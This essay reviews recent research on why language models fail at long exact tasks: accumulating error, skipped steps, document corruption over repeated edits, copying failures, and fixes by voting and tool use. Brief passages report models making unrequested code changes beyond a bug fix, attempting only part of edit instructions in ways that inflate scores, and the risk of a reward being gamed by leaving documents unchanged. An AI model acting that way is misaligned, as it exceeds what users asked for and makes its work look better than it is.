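Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, try to predict how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. They note that each step of a simple procedure depends on only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. The network should attend only to those tokens, but it also gives some attention to irrelevant ones, which makes its internal result slightly inaccurate. These inaccuracies add up over the task. The network still outputs the right token while their total is small, but outputs a wrong one once the total passes a threshold.

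To turn this into a formula, let c be the length of the task, measured in digits, list entries or moves. The total deviation can point in q independent directions. In each direction it follows a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation σc. It grows in proportion to c because the same slightly wrong attention settings apply to every token, so the errors tend to push the same way. The model makes a mistake if the total deviation is larger than the threshold τ. The accuracy is then

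a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ².

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The parameter r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The typical deviation reaches the threshold when the length is 1/√r. To handle tasks ten times as long with the same accuracy, a model would have to reduce its typical deviation per token tenfold.

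Raju and Netrapalli's version of the Tower of Hanoi gives the model an explicit rule for each move and shuffles the disk labels, so the model can't recite a memorized solution. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best fit is r = 0.000075 and q = 3, which puts 1/√r at about 115 moves. The table compares the resulting curve with one that has a constant error rate per move and the same accuracy at 100 moves. All the figures in the table are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

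| Moves | Accuracy with a threshold | Accuracy with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | practically 100% | 93% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |
| 400 | 3% | 30% |

With a constant error rate, accuracy starts falling at once, but with a threshold it stays almost perfect for a while and then drops quickly, much like the collapse the Apple team reported. A tester who stopped at 50 moves would see almost no errors and have no warning of the drop.

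The constant-rate formula, pⁿ, assumes that whether each step is correct is independent of the other steps. Raju and Netrapalli argue that errors within one problem are correlated, because the same faulty attention settings affect every step. They report that a formula of the pⁿ type fits their data poorly, but they don't show its fit alongside that of their own formula.

They tested their own formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning, using about 200,000 prompts and eight tasks:

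- reversing a list
- applying a chain of multiplications and additions
- choosing non-adjacent list entries with the largest sum
- the Tower of Hanoi
- adding decimal numbers
- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed method
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying a number by 7,869

The formula matched the measured accuracy well in almost every case, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary decimal addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model switches methods as the numbers get longer, which would also help explain why Bie and colleagues sometimes found higher accuracy on longer sums. When the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Pro follow a fixed seven-step method, its accuracy fit the formula.

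The evidence supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the explanation in terms of attention. The formula would fit about equally well on average if deviations grew with the square root of the length, as independent errors would. The values of q are also hard to interpret. In binary addition, each correct digit has only one wrong alternative, yet the fitted values run from about 5 to 10. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven-step addition, q is 0.56, which can't be a count of the directions in which a model could go wrong.

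One experiment gives some support to the explanation that a network has trouble attending to the right digit. If it does, labeling each digit should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then outperformed even Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. Its fitted noise r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, which makes 1/√r about 2.4 times as long. But the new prompt also had Flash write out more of the working, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

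### Procedures of five to 95 steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 55,000 arithmetic procedures. Each procedure starts with two numbers and uses earlier results to calculate new ones. For example, if the inputs are 6 and 2, the steps might be 6 + 2 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 16 − 8 = 8. The models had to return only the final value.

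Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on five-step procedures to 20 percent on 95-step procedures. It fell by another 24 percentage points when the procedure drew on results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. The models almost never corrected a wrong answer later in the same output.

These averages also don't fit a constant error rate. An accuracy of 63 percent over five steps corresponds to about 91 percent per step. At that rate, about one in 6,500 attempts would succeed after 95 steps, but the observed rate was one in five. Much of the gap probably comes from errors clustering in the harder procedures. Accuracy was about 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication produced results larger than 10¹⁹⁰, so some failures reflect difficult arithmetic and not just the length of the procedure.

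Many of the failures were outputs without a readable answer rather than wrong numbers. As the procedure grew from five steps to 95, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by 25 percentage points, which could account for more than half of the drop in accuracy. Models that showed their working also became more likely to write out fewer steps than the procedure required. Panda and colleagues didn't test any of the leading commercial models, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the best current models perform.

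### Why long procedures fail

The research offers three explanations for these failures: the models can't reason, small errors build up, or the models don't write out long answers in full. None of these explanations depends on how many kinds of task a model can handle, and no experiment here compares a general model with a narrow one on the same procedure.

If the models failed because they couldn't work out a method, giving them one should help. It made no difference on the two Apple puzzles where Shojaee and colleagues tried it, and they took this as evidence of a deeper problem with following logical steps. But we would also expect this result if the models already knew the method and only had trouble carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues' results favor this second explanation, since their models had the whole plan and could do each step.

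The river crossing is harder to explain this way, because errors have little chance to build up over four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. That would fit the claim that ordinary training, not the network itself, is the obstacle.

Accumulated noise accounts well for the gradual loss of accuracy on tasks with a given rule, and for wrong moves in the middle of an otherwise correct list. But *LEAD* (2026) finds that errors in long chains of reasoning concentrate on a few hard steps, much as errors in addition concentrate on close carries. Noise also doesn't explain why several of Pai and Xian's long runs skipped the same eight rounds, jumping from round 39 to round 48.

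Stopping early or skipping steps better explains such gaps, as well as the missing answers in Panda and colleagues' tests and the shrinking reasoning in Apple's. It can't explain a wrong move by itself, but it could make one more likely, because a model that cuts its reasoning short on a larger puzzle has less written work to rely on. This may be why Claude failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

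## Editing documents over many rounds

When a model makes a mistake while editing a document, the mistake stays in the file, and the next edit starts from the damaged version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage builds up this way. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and sheet music. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of editing tasks (usually five to ten), and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the tasks don't need.

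Grading thousands of edits by hand would be slow, so the three Microsoft researchers paired each instruction to change a document with another to undo the change. A perfect model would return the original document, so nobody has to write a correct version of the intermediate stage. Each instruction goes to the model in a new session, with no indication of whether it makes a change or undoes one. The main test chains ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions.

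### A ledger, split and merged

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the second is to merge the files back into one, in date order. Other tasks for the ledger include converting the amounts to euros and splitting the entries by who was reimbursed.

Splitting and merging ledger files shouldn't change any entry, but a model without tools has to write out every entry again each time. It could put a $41.20 entry for printer paper in the wrong file, leave it out, or copy the amount as $42.10, and the next session would have no original to check against. Over 20 interactions, the model would write about 80,000 tokens for a 4,000-token ledger, and every token would have to be right to keep the ledger exact.

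The scoring allows changes in form that preserve the meaning. For each field, a program parses the document into its parts and compares them with the original's. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 percent of the score, and the tips count for 20 percent. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

The table shows scores for five of the 19 models. The last column shows how much would be left if every round trip lost the same share as the first.

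| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

On average, the 19 models lost half of the content. Newer models did much better. GPT-4o, from November 2024, ended at 14.7 percent, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, ended at 71.5 percent. A good first round trip doesn't reliably predict later results, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after the first one but finished 16 points apart.

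Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98 percent after 20 interactions, so a model can be ready without being exact. Gemini 3.1 Pro met this standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field where most models met it.

A model that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score under this method. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge about 12,400 individual steps, and it classified 94 percent of them as attempts to follow at least part of the instruction. But in about one step in six, the models attempted only part of it. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

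### Why the loss slows down

GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 percent of the content in its first round trip but only 0.8 percent of what remained in its tenth. The loss continued when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, after which 58.7 percent of the content remained.

Repeated tasks explain part of the slowdown. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips reuse earlier ones. In a separate test on fewer documents, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 percent when it repeated a single edit for all ten round trips, compared with 66.9 percent when it cycled through different edits. A model seems to make most of its mistakes on a particular edit the first few times it performs that edit. A worker who delegates a new task each time might therefore see faster damage than the main test shows.

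Averaging over easy and hard documents also flattens the curve. If half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 11.4 percent in every round trip, the average after one round trip would be 94.3 percent, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten it would be 65 percent, well above the 56 percent expected if every document lost content at the same rate.

The damage is very uneven. For every model, at least 80 percent of the loss came from round trips in which it lost ten points or more. GPT-5.4 had a failure of this size in 13.9 percent of its first round trips. Had that rate held in every round trip, 78 percent of its runs would have had at least one such failure by the end, but only 55 percent did. The remaining runs had small losses or none over all 20 interactions.

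These failures are hard to spot because the strongest models mostly alter content instead of dropping it. Missing items account for about a quarter of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with more than two thirds for GPT-4o. A bookkeeper who checked a ledger edited by either Claude model by counting its entries would miss most of the damage.

Scores also fall further on longer documents. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 percent on documents of about 10,000. The score measures a share of the content, so if every token carried the same independent risk of error, long and short documents would score about the same. The gap suggests that the model becomes less reliable per token as the document grows, although this test covered only five fields.

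### Tools that rewrite the whole file

A model could avoid much of this copying if it changed only the relevant part of the file. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python scripts. All four did worse with the tools, by six points on average. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 percent and GPT-4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4.

For GPT-5.4, the gap arose entirely in the first round trip, when it scored 89.2 percent with tools and 94.3 percent without. After that, it kept a slightly larger share of the remaining content with tools than without.

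Laban and colleagues give two main reasons for the poor results. With tools, the models had to read two to five times as much text, and long contexts tend to make models less accurate. The tasks also need some understanding of the document, so a short script alone can't do them. The models often went back to writing out whole files. GPT-5.4 used code for 45 percent of its edits, and GPT-4.1 for 10 percent.

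The setup had no tool for replacing one passage and leaving the rest alone, though many coding products have one. In Claude Code and most similar products, the model supplies the exact old text and its replacement, and a program makes the swap (blog.can.ac, 2026). Text outside that passage can't change. The model still has to copy the old text exactly, but if it gets a character wrong, the program finds no match and leaves the file unchanged.

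Models also need to follow the editing tool's format. OpenAI's Codex uses its own patch format for edits, and in the blog's test of that format, 50.7 percent of Grok 4's patches and 46.2 percent of GLM-4.7's failed.

Replacing single passages would help less with the Hack Club ledger, because every entry has to move. Laban told VentureBeat that models can't yet write reliable programs on the fly for so many kinds of file. He recommends narrow tools for each field, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

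Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from May 2026, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and warns against treating its simple tool setup as representative of commercial products. The benchmark measures damage to content, not whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user, and it assumes that hardly anyone checks the work between steps. The note plausibly claims that real products can limit the damage with verification and specialized tools, but it gives no measurements.

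Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 results for a better tool setup or for models released later in 2026. Laban expects models to reach near-perfect scores soon if progress continues at the same pace, so the figures above may already be well below what the best systems can do.

### Why Python survives

Python files lost less than 1 percent on average, according to Microsoft. To find out what makes a document easy to preserve, Laban and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's scores on single round trips with features of the text. The model scored higher on documents with many repeated phrases, numbers and punctuation marks, and lower on documents that read like ordinary prose. But the largest of these effects was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, too small to explain why Python stands out so much.

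Training probably explains more. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, and Laban and colleagues point out that models tend to do best in fields where such rewards exist. No standard test checks whether a model has kept a recipe intact. The 52 parsers could provide one, and Laban and colleagues propose using them for training, with safeguards against models learning to leave the document unchanged. If models then preserved recipes and expense reports as well as they preserve Python, that would be good evidence that ordinary training is the obstacle.

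Code may also contain more clues to its own correct form. If a model misspells a function's name in one place, the other places where the name appears show the right spelling. But if the model changes an amount in an expense report, the new amount may not conflict with anything else on the page.

A program can survive in this sense and still change, because the scoring ignores changes that don't affect the content. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) looked at how much code a model changes when it fixes a bug whose smallest possible repair is known. Many strong models fixed the bug but also added checks or restructured code that already worked. With high reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 82.3 percent of the tasks on its first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7, which combined high accuracy with small edits. GPT-5.5's extra changes look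 more like a habit of making unrequested improvements than like copying errors, and Opus 4.7 shows that a general model doesn't have to have this habit.

### Finding a passage and copying it

DELEGATE-52 requires a model to find each entry, decide where it belongs and copy it correctly. Models have become much better at finding things. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes the MRCR test, in which a long conversation contains the same request several times and the model must retrieve one particular instance. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on the version with eight instances, for contexts of 512,000 to a million tokens. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.3 percent for the company's new model at that length, and 100 percent at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

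That progress doesn't necessarily carry over to document editing. GPT-5.4 damaged files when its whole context was only around 15,000 tokens, so extreme length can't have caused the damage. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that a model can have the right information and still fail to copy it exactly, because training minimizes only the average error. György and colleagues describe the same gap.

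Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three small models to copy passages of contracts, scientific papers and code from their context. The models mainly erred by replacing a word with a plausible alternative partway through or by copying past the end of the passage. Zhang and colleagues measured the margin between the model's scores for the next source token and the best alternative. The margin was usually large for correctly copied tokens, and mistakes clustered where it was close to zero, much as errors in addition cluster at close carries.

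Their remedy, CopyGen, is an add-on that proposes a stretch of the source text and has the model score it token by token. It slightly adjusts the margins, then keeps the text up to the first token that fails. CopyGen raised the share of exact copies by about 35 percent relative to the models' original rate, without changing their weights. The models still made mistakes, but the gain in exactness did not reduce their range.

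*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that even leading models, which are much larger, fail to copy repetitive text, though they copy random strings accurately. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 models wrote too many in one case, stopped early in another and returned nothing in a third.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copied highly repetitive strings of two symbols. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50 percent, although the strings were far shorter than the models' context limits. The models also made mistakes when converting a list of 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list.

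A model can copy a string in two natural ways. It can match the context by finding the last few symbols it wrote in the source and copying whatever comes next. This works for ordinary text but not for a string like 0110111, where 011 is followed once by 0 and once by 1, so the match doesn't determine the next symbol. The model can instead keep track of its position and copy the symbols in order. This always works, but the distance from each symbol to its copy depends on the length of the string, so the model has to work out the distance anew each time.

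Wen, Zhang and colleagues looked inside a small transformer trained to copy and found a mixture of both methods. They also proved that a two-layer network can copy by position, up to a length that depends on the size of its weights. So, as with multiplication, the network can represent a correct method, but training leads it to a less reliable one.

The benefit of repeated phrases in DELEGATE-52 doesn't necessarily contradict these results. Even in the most repetitive category of documents, only about 7 percent of five-word sequences occurred more than once, so a model still had plenty of distinctive text to help it track its position in the document.

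Wen, Zhang and colleagues then changed how the network represents positions. Each token gets a row and a column instead of one running number, and each line break starts a new row. If the copy starts on a new line, each symbol is the same number of columns away from its original, usually zero, however long the string is. With this change, a one-layer network trained on strings of up to 100 symbols perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times that length.

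The change also worked in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. After extra training on copying, the largest copied repetitive strings almost perfectly, and the models did about as well as standard ones on common-sense questions. Qwen3-8B, a larger model with the usual position numbers, still failed after the same extra training. Nobody has yet shown that the new numbering works as well in a model the size of GPT-5.5. The simple version depends on line breaks, although Wen, Zhang and colleagues built another that learns where to start a new row.

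## Correcting errors by splitting and voting

A single mistake ruins a long procedure when nothing catches it before the next step. Designers of early computers had the same problem because vacuum tubes sometimes failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952 lectures, published 1956), von Neumann worked out how a machine could be far more reliable than its parts.

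His simplest method is to feed the same data to three identical machines and accept whatever result at least two of them give. If each machine errs with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If each machine errs 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in about one run in 3,400.

But something has to count the votes, and von Neumann assumed that the counter was built from unreliable parts too. If the counter errs with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

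ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 0.5 percent, the three machines above give a wrong result 0.53 percent of the time. Extra copies can't bring this below 0.5 percent, because the last part in the chain can still fail. If ε is one sixth or more, repeated rounds of voting move the error rate towards 50 percent.

Von Neumann got around this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of lines. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93 percent of its lines are on, and "no" if at most 7 percent are. After every operation, additional parts take majority votes among randomly mixed lines, which pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. If its parts failed 0.5 percent of the time, it would need about 14,000 copies of everything. Using 25 percent more copies would make it about 1,600 times as reliable.

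These figures depend on parts failing independently and at a constant rate, and von Neumann called the constant rate unrealistic. He also warned that without random mixing, a machine whose output feeds back into its input might perpetuate its mistakes. Language models have a similar weakness, because errors in their context make further errors more likely.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied splitting and voting to the Tower of Hanoi. Its system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't trained to reason at length before answering. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In Apple's tests, much stronger models working alone began to fail at seven or eight disks.

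MAKER makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt gives the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returns the move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program copies that position into the next prompt. Each prompt includes only the most recent move, so a long history can't cause mistakes.

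A wrong position would still ruin everything after it, so MAKER repeats each question until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To see how well this works, suppose that there are only two possible answers, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, with w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is

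pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ.

Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins this mirror image, which has probability

pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ.

The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, regardless of w. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image, the same ratio gives the overall odds in favor of the right answer. The probability of getting the step right is therefore

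1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of a flawless run is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. The table gives this chance for p = 0.99 and the 20-disk puzzle.

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
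| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. For any fixed lead k, the system can still reliably complete only tasks of limited length, and it isn't strictly exact. But Meyerson and colleagues point out that ordinary computers also depend on error correction, because bits occasionally flip in memory or in transmission.

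For replies of normal length, GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate on the order of one in 1,000, which is lower than the rate assumed in the table. Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3, aiming for a 95 percent chance of a flawless run. By the formula, that is enough if the model errs on at most about one step in 275.

The run needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. The shortest reply in the first round of voting was 256 tokens, so the model probably wrote at least 800 million tokens. A conventional program of a few lines can print the same moves in seconds. Meyerson and colleagues chose a small model because the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more.

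Splitting the task into single moves also kept the cost down. Even at p = 0.99, a call that had to produce 1,000 moves would almost never get them all right, so collecting enough matching answers would mean paying for many failed attempts.

### Discarding suspect answers

MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. In one of them, the model tried to move a disk that had another on top, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit the token limit.

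Long or badly formatted replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they tended to recur on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong on far more steps than that when the software accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting. Discarding those replies reduced the number.

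Some shared errors remained. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, more than any other step. The prompt listed the disks on one peg from bottom to top, starting with 14 and ending with 2. In the losing replies, the model mistook disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer got three votes ahead, and its lead grew when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples.

People did much to make the run succeed by choosing the strategy, defining the steps, and writing the program that passed the position from each step to the next and counted the votes. That program makes practically no errors, which is one reason MAKER needed only a few votes per step when von Neumann's machine needed thousands of copies. GPT-4.1 mini can attempt many kinds of task, but this version of MAKER can only solve the Tower of Hanoi. The run shows that a general model can do long exact work once somebody has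 reduced the work to a rule that a conventional program could also follow.

A preliminary experiment left more of the planning to the model. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every test pair of five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of the six-digit pairs. This is closer to combining exactness with flexibility, although the problems are much smaller than the million-move puzzle.

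### Carrying four numbers through MD5

In the MD5 experiment, by contrast, GPT OSS 120B had to keep track of the state itself through 196 tool calls. Pai and Xian got 21 correct fingerprints from 34 completed runs, which would correspond to about one mistake in 400 calls if every call carried the same risk. If the 71 unfinished or aborted runs are counted as failures, the rate would be about one in 120.

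Each of the 64 rounds takes three tool calls. One fetches the round's constants, one combines three of the four 32-bit numbers a, b, c and d, and one mixes the result into a new number. No tool shifts the numbers afterward, so the model has to do it itself: a gets the old value of d, d gets the old c, c gets the old b, and b gets the new number. The model made mistakes most often at this step.

In a second version, Pai and Xian replaced the tools with more copies of the same model, so no conventional program did any of the arithmetic. Each copy received one self-contained calculation, and the software took the majority of three answers. The typical mistake came from the 32-bit limit, which requires sums to wrap around at 4,294,967,296. A total of 9,000,000,000, for example, requires subtracting that number twice, which leaves 410,065,408, but the model sometimes subtracted it only once.

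Voting removed most of these slips, and together the models could compute correct fingerprints, though Pai and Xian give no success rate for this version. The failures came mostly from the copy that carried the four numbers, whose decisions weren't voted on. If that copy made a mistake, the run failed even when every arithmetic error was corrected.

Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the context hurt performance more than any other change Pai and Xian tried. GPT OSS writes that reasoning in a separate channel, and moving the same text into its ordinary messages didn't help. The model then usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Results also depended on which company served the model. On a second provider's servers, the same model produced no correct fingerprint in 73 logged runs, although these too include aborted runs.

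This model needed its old reasoning, while MAKER worked well without any, probably because MAKER's program restates the full position before every move. In the MD5 test, the model had to work out from its own history which number now had which role.

Voting on those decisions might also have helped with random mistakes. If these occurred once in 400 calls, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would in theory raise the chance of a correct run from 62 percent to 99.9 percent. But not all the mistakes were random. The jump from round 39 to round 48 occurred in seven of the long runs and in none of the successful ones. If a model tends to make the same mistake at the same point, more votes may just repeat it.

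### Steps that most votes get wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé found that such steps can defeat voting completely. They used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which an empty cell separates a row of red checkers from a row of blue ones. The player swaps the two colors by sliding a checker into the gap or jumping it over one checker of the other color. With n checkers of each color, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, each call covered one move, and the prompt included a strategy.

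With 11 checkers of each color, or 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14 percent of runs without voting and in 76 percent with voting that required a three-vote lead. With 12 of each color, or 168 moves, it succeeded in only 16 percent of runs with voting. The model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate never exceeded about 8 percent on any step, which helps explain why voting works so well there.

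The voting formula shows what happens when p falls below one half:

| Chance that one vote is right | Step right with k = 3 | Step right with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 23% | 2% |

On a step where the model is right 40 percent of the time, voting makes a wrong result more likely, and a stricter vote makes it more likely still. High average accuracy doesn't help, because one such step is enough to make the whole run fail.

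Most errors in Checkers Jumping came from writing out the new position, not from choosing the move. o4-mini tended to drop one checker from a long block of reds, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a block of blues. Leading models have similar trouble copying repetitive text. Each disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number, and Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help too, but they didn't test it.

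Their own remedy, LEAD, gives the model some context back. It first samples several answers for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight-move sequences, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The software discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then counts the remaining sequences' answers for the disputed move.

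Splitting a task as finely as possible can remove context that the model needs. On one hard move with 15 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, 74 percent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in all runs with 11 checkers of each color, 56 percent of runs with 12 and 76 percent with 13. The method used about seven million tokens for the 195 moves of the 13-checker puzzle, nearly five times as many as ordinary voting. LEAD can fail if the first samples all agree on a wrong answer. With 17 checkers of each color, GPT-5.2's first samples did this so often that Pushkin and Abbé compared 70 samples per move instead of 17.

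### When voting works

Voting works on a step if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one, which doesn't always require the model to be right more than half the time. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time and spreads the other 60 percent evenly over six wrong answers. The right answer is four times as likely as each wrong one and will usually win the vote. If the 60 percent all goes to one wrong answer, that answer will usually win instead.

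So voting depends on how often wrong answers coincide, and reasoning makes them coincide more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-weight model matched rose from 38 to 51 percent with reasoning. But reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, which left fewer problems for voting to fix. Averaged over ten comparisons, the share of problems that a model got right in fewer than half of its attempts fell from 37 to 14 percent.

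More votes can't fully overcome shared errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated ones are worth,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a proof that, as the number of votes grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

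Asking different models might help avoid this, but they can share mistakes too. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves in Checkers Jumping differed considerably from model to model, so a mixed group might do better there. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always match it.

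The software also has to recognize when two answers are the same. This is easy for a move in the Tower of Hanoi, which has one correct form, but two correct programs can look completely different. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five samples raised the score on short programming problems by only two percentage points. The paper's system instead runs the candidate programs and uses the results to choose between them.

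## Handing the calculation to code

Running a program can also replace the model's own calculation. In tool use, a model calls an outside program, such as a Python interpreter, and reads back the result. Suppose a user asks how many screws a factory packed over two years, if each carton holds 2,696 screws and the factory filled 4,850 cartons last year and 12 percent more this year. A model with an interpreter goes through four steps:

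1. It decides to call the interpreter instead of answering directly.
2. It translates the words into a program, such as `print(2696 * (4850 + 4850 * 112 // 100))`.
3. The interpreter runs the program, and the surrounding software adds the output, 27720272, to the context.
4. The model reads the output and writes "27,720,272 screws".

Only the third step is exact, and it would stay exact with 100-digit numbers. The other three are ordinary next-token prediction. If the model overlooks "over two years" and counts only this year's cartons, the interpreter will run that calculation correctly and return 14,644,672, which is the wrong answer to the question.

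Let c be the chance that the model calls the tool, t the chance that it translates the question correctly, r the chance that it reports the output correctly, and d the chance that it gets the arithmetic right unaided. If these are independent, the chance of a right answer is

c × t × r + (1 − c) × t × d.

In this example, a model calls the tool on 95 percent of questions (c = 0.95), translates 98 percent of those into code correctly (t = 0.98) and copies the result correctly 99.9 percent of the time (r = 0.999). These three values are made up. Without the tool, the model is right 14 percent of the time (d = 0.14), which is about GPT-5's accuracy on 15-digit products at its lowest reasoning setting. Overall, it gets 93.7 percent of questions right, or 63 wrong in 1,000. About 43 of those errors come from the 50 questions where it skipped the tool, 19 from bad translations and one from miscopying.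 If it always called the tool, it would get 97.9 percent right.

At that rate, a job with 50 separate calculations would be entirely correct only about 35 percent of the time. But if all 50 follow the same rule, the model can write one loop and has to translate the rule into code correctly only once.

The approach goes back to *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) and *PAL*, short for program-aided language models (Gao and colleagues, 2023). In both, the model wrote its reasoning as a program and an interpreter did the computing. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) report early gains of up to 13.5 percent on grade-school mathematics. Schick and colleagues (2023) showed with Toolformer that a model could learn for itself when to call a tool.

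### A proof about unreachable answers

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue that tools let a model give answers it would otherwise never give, rather than merely making it more accurate. They start from a known limit of reinforcement learning, which can only make an answer more likely if the model already produces it occasionally, because a right answer that never appears can't be rewarded.

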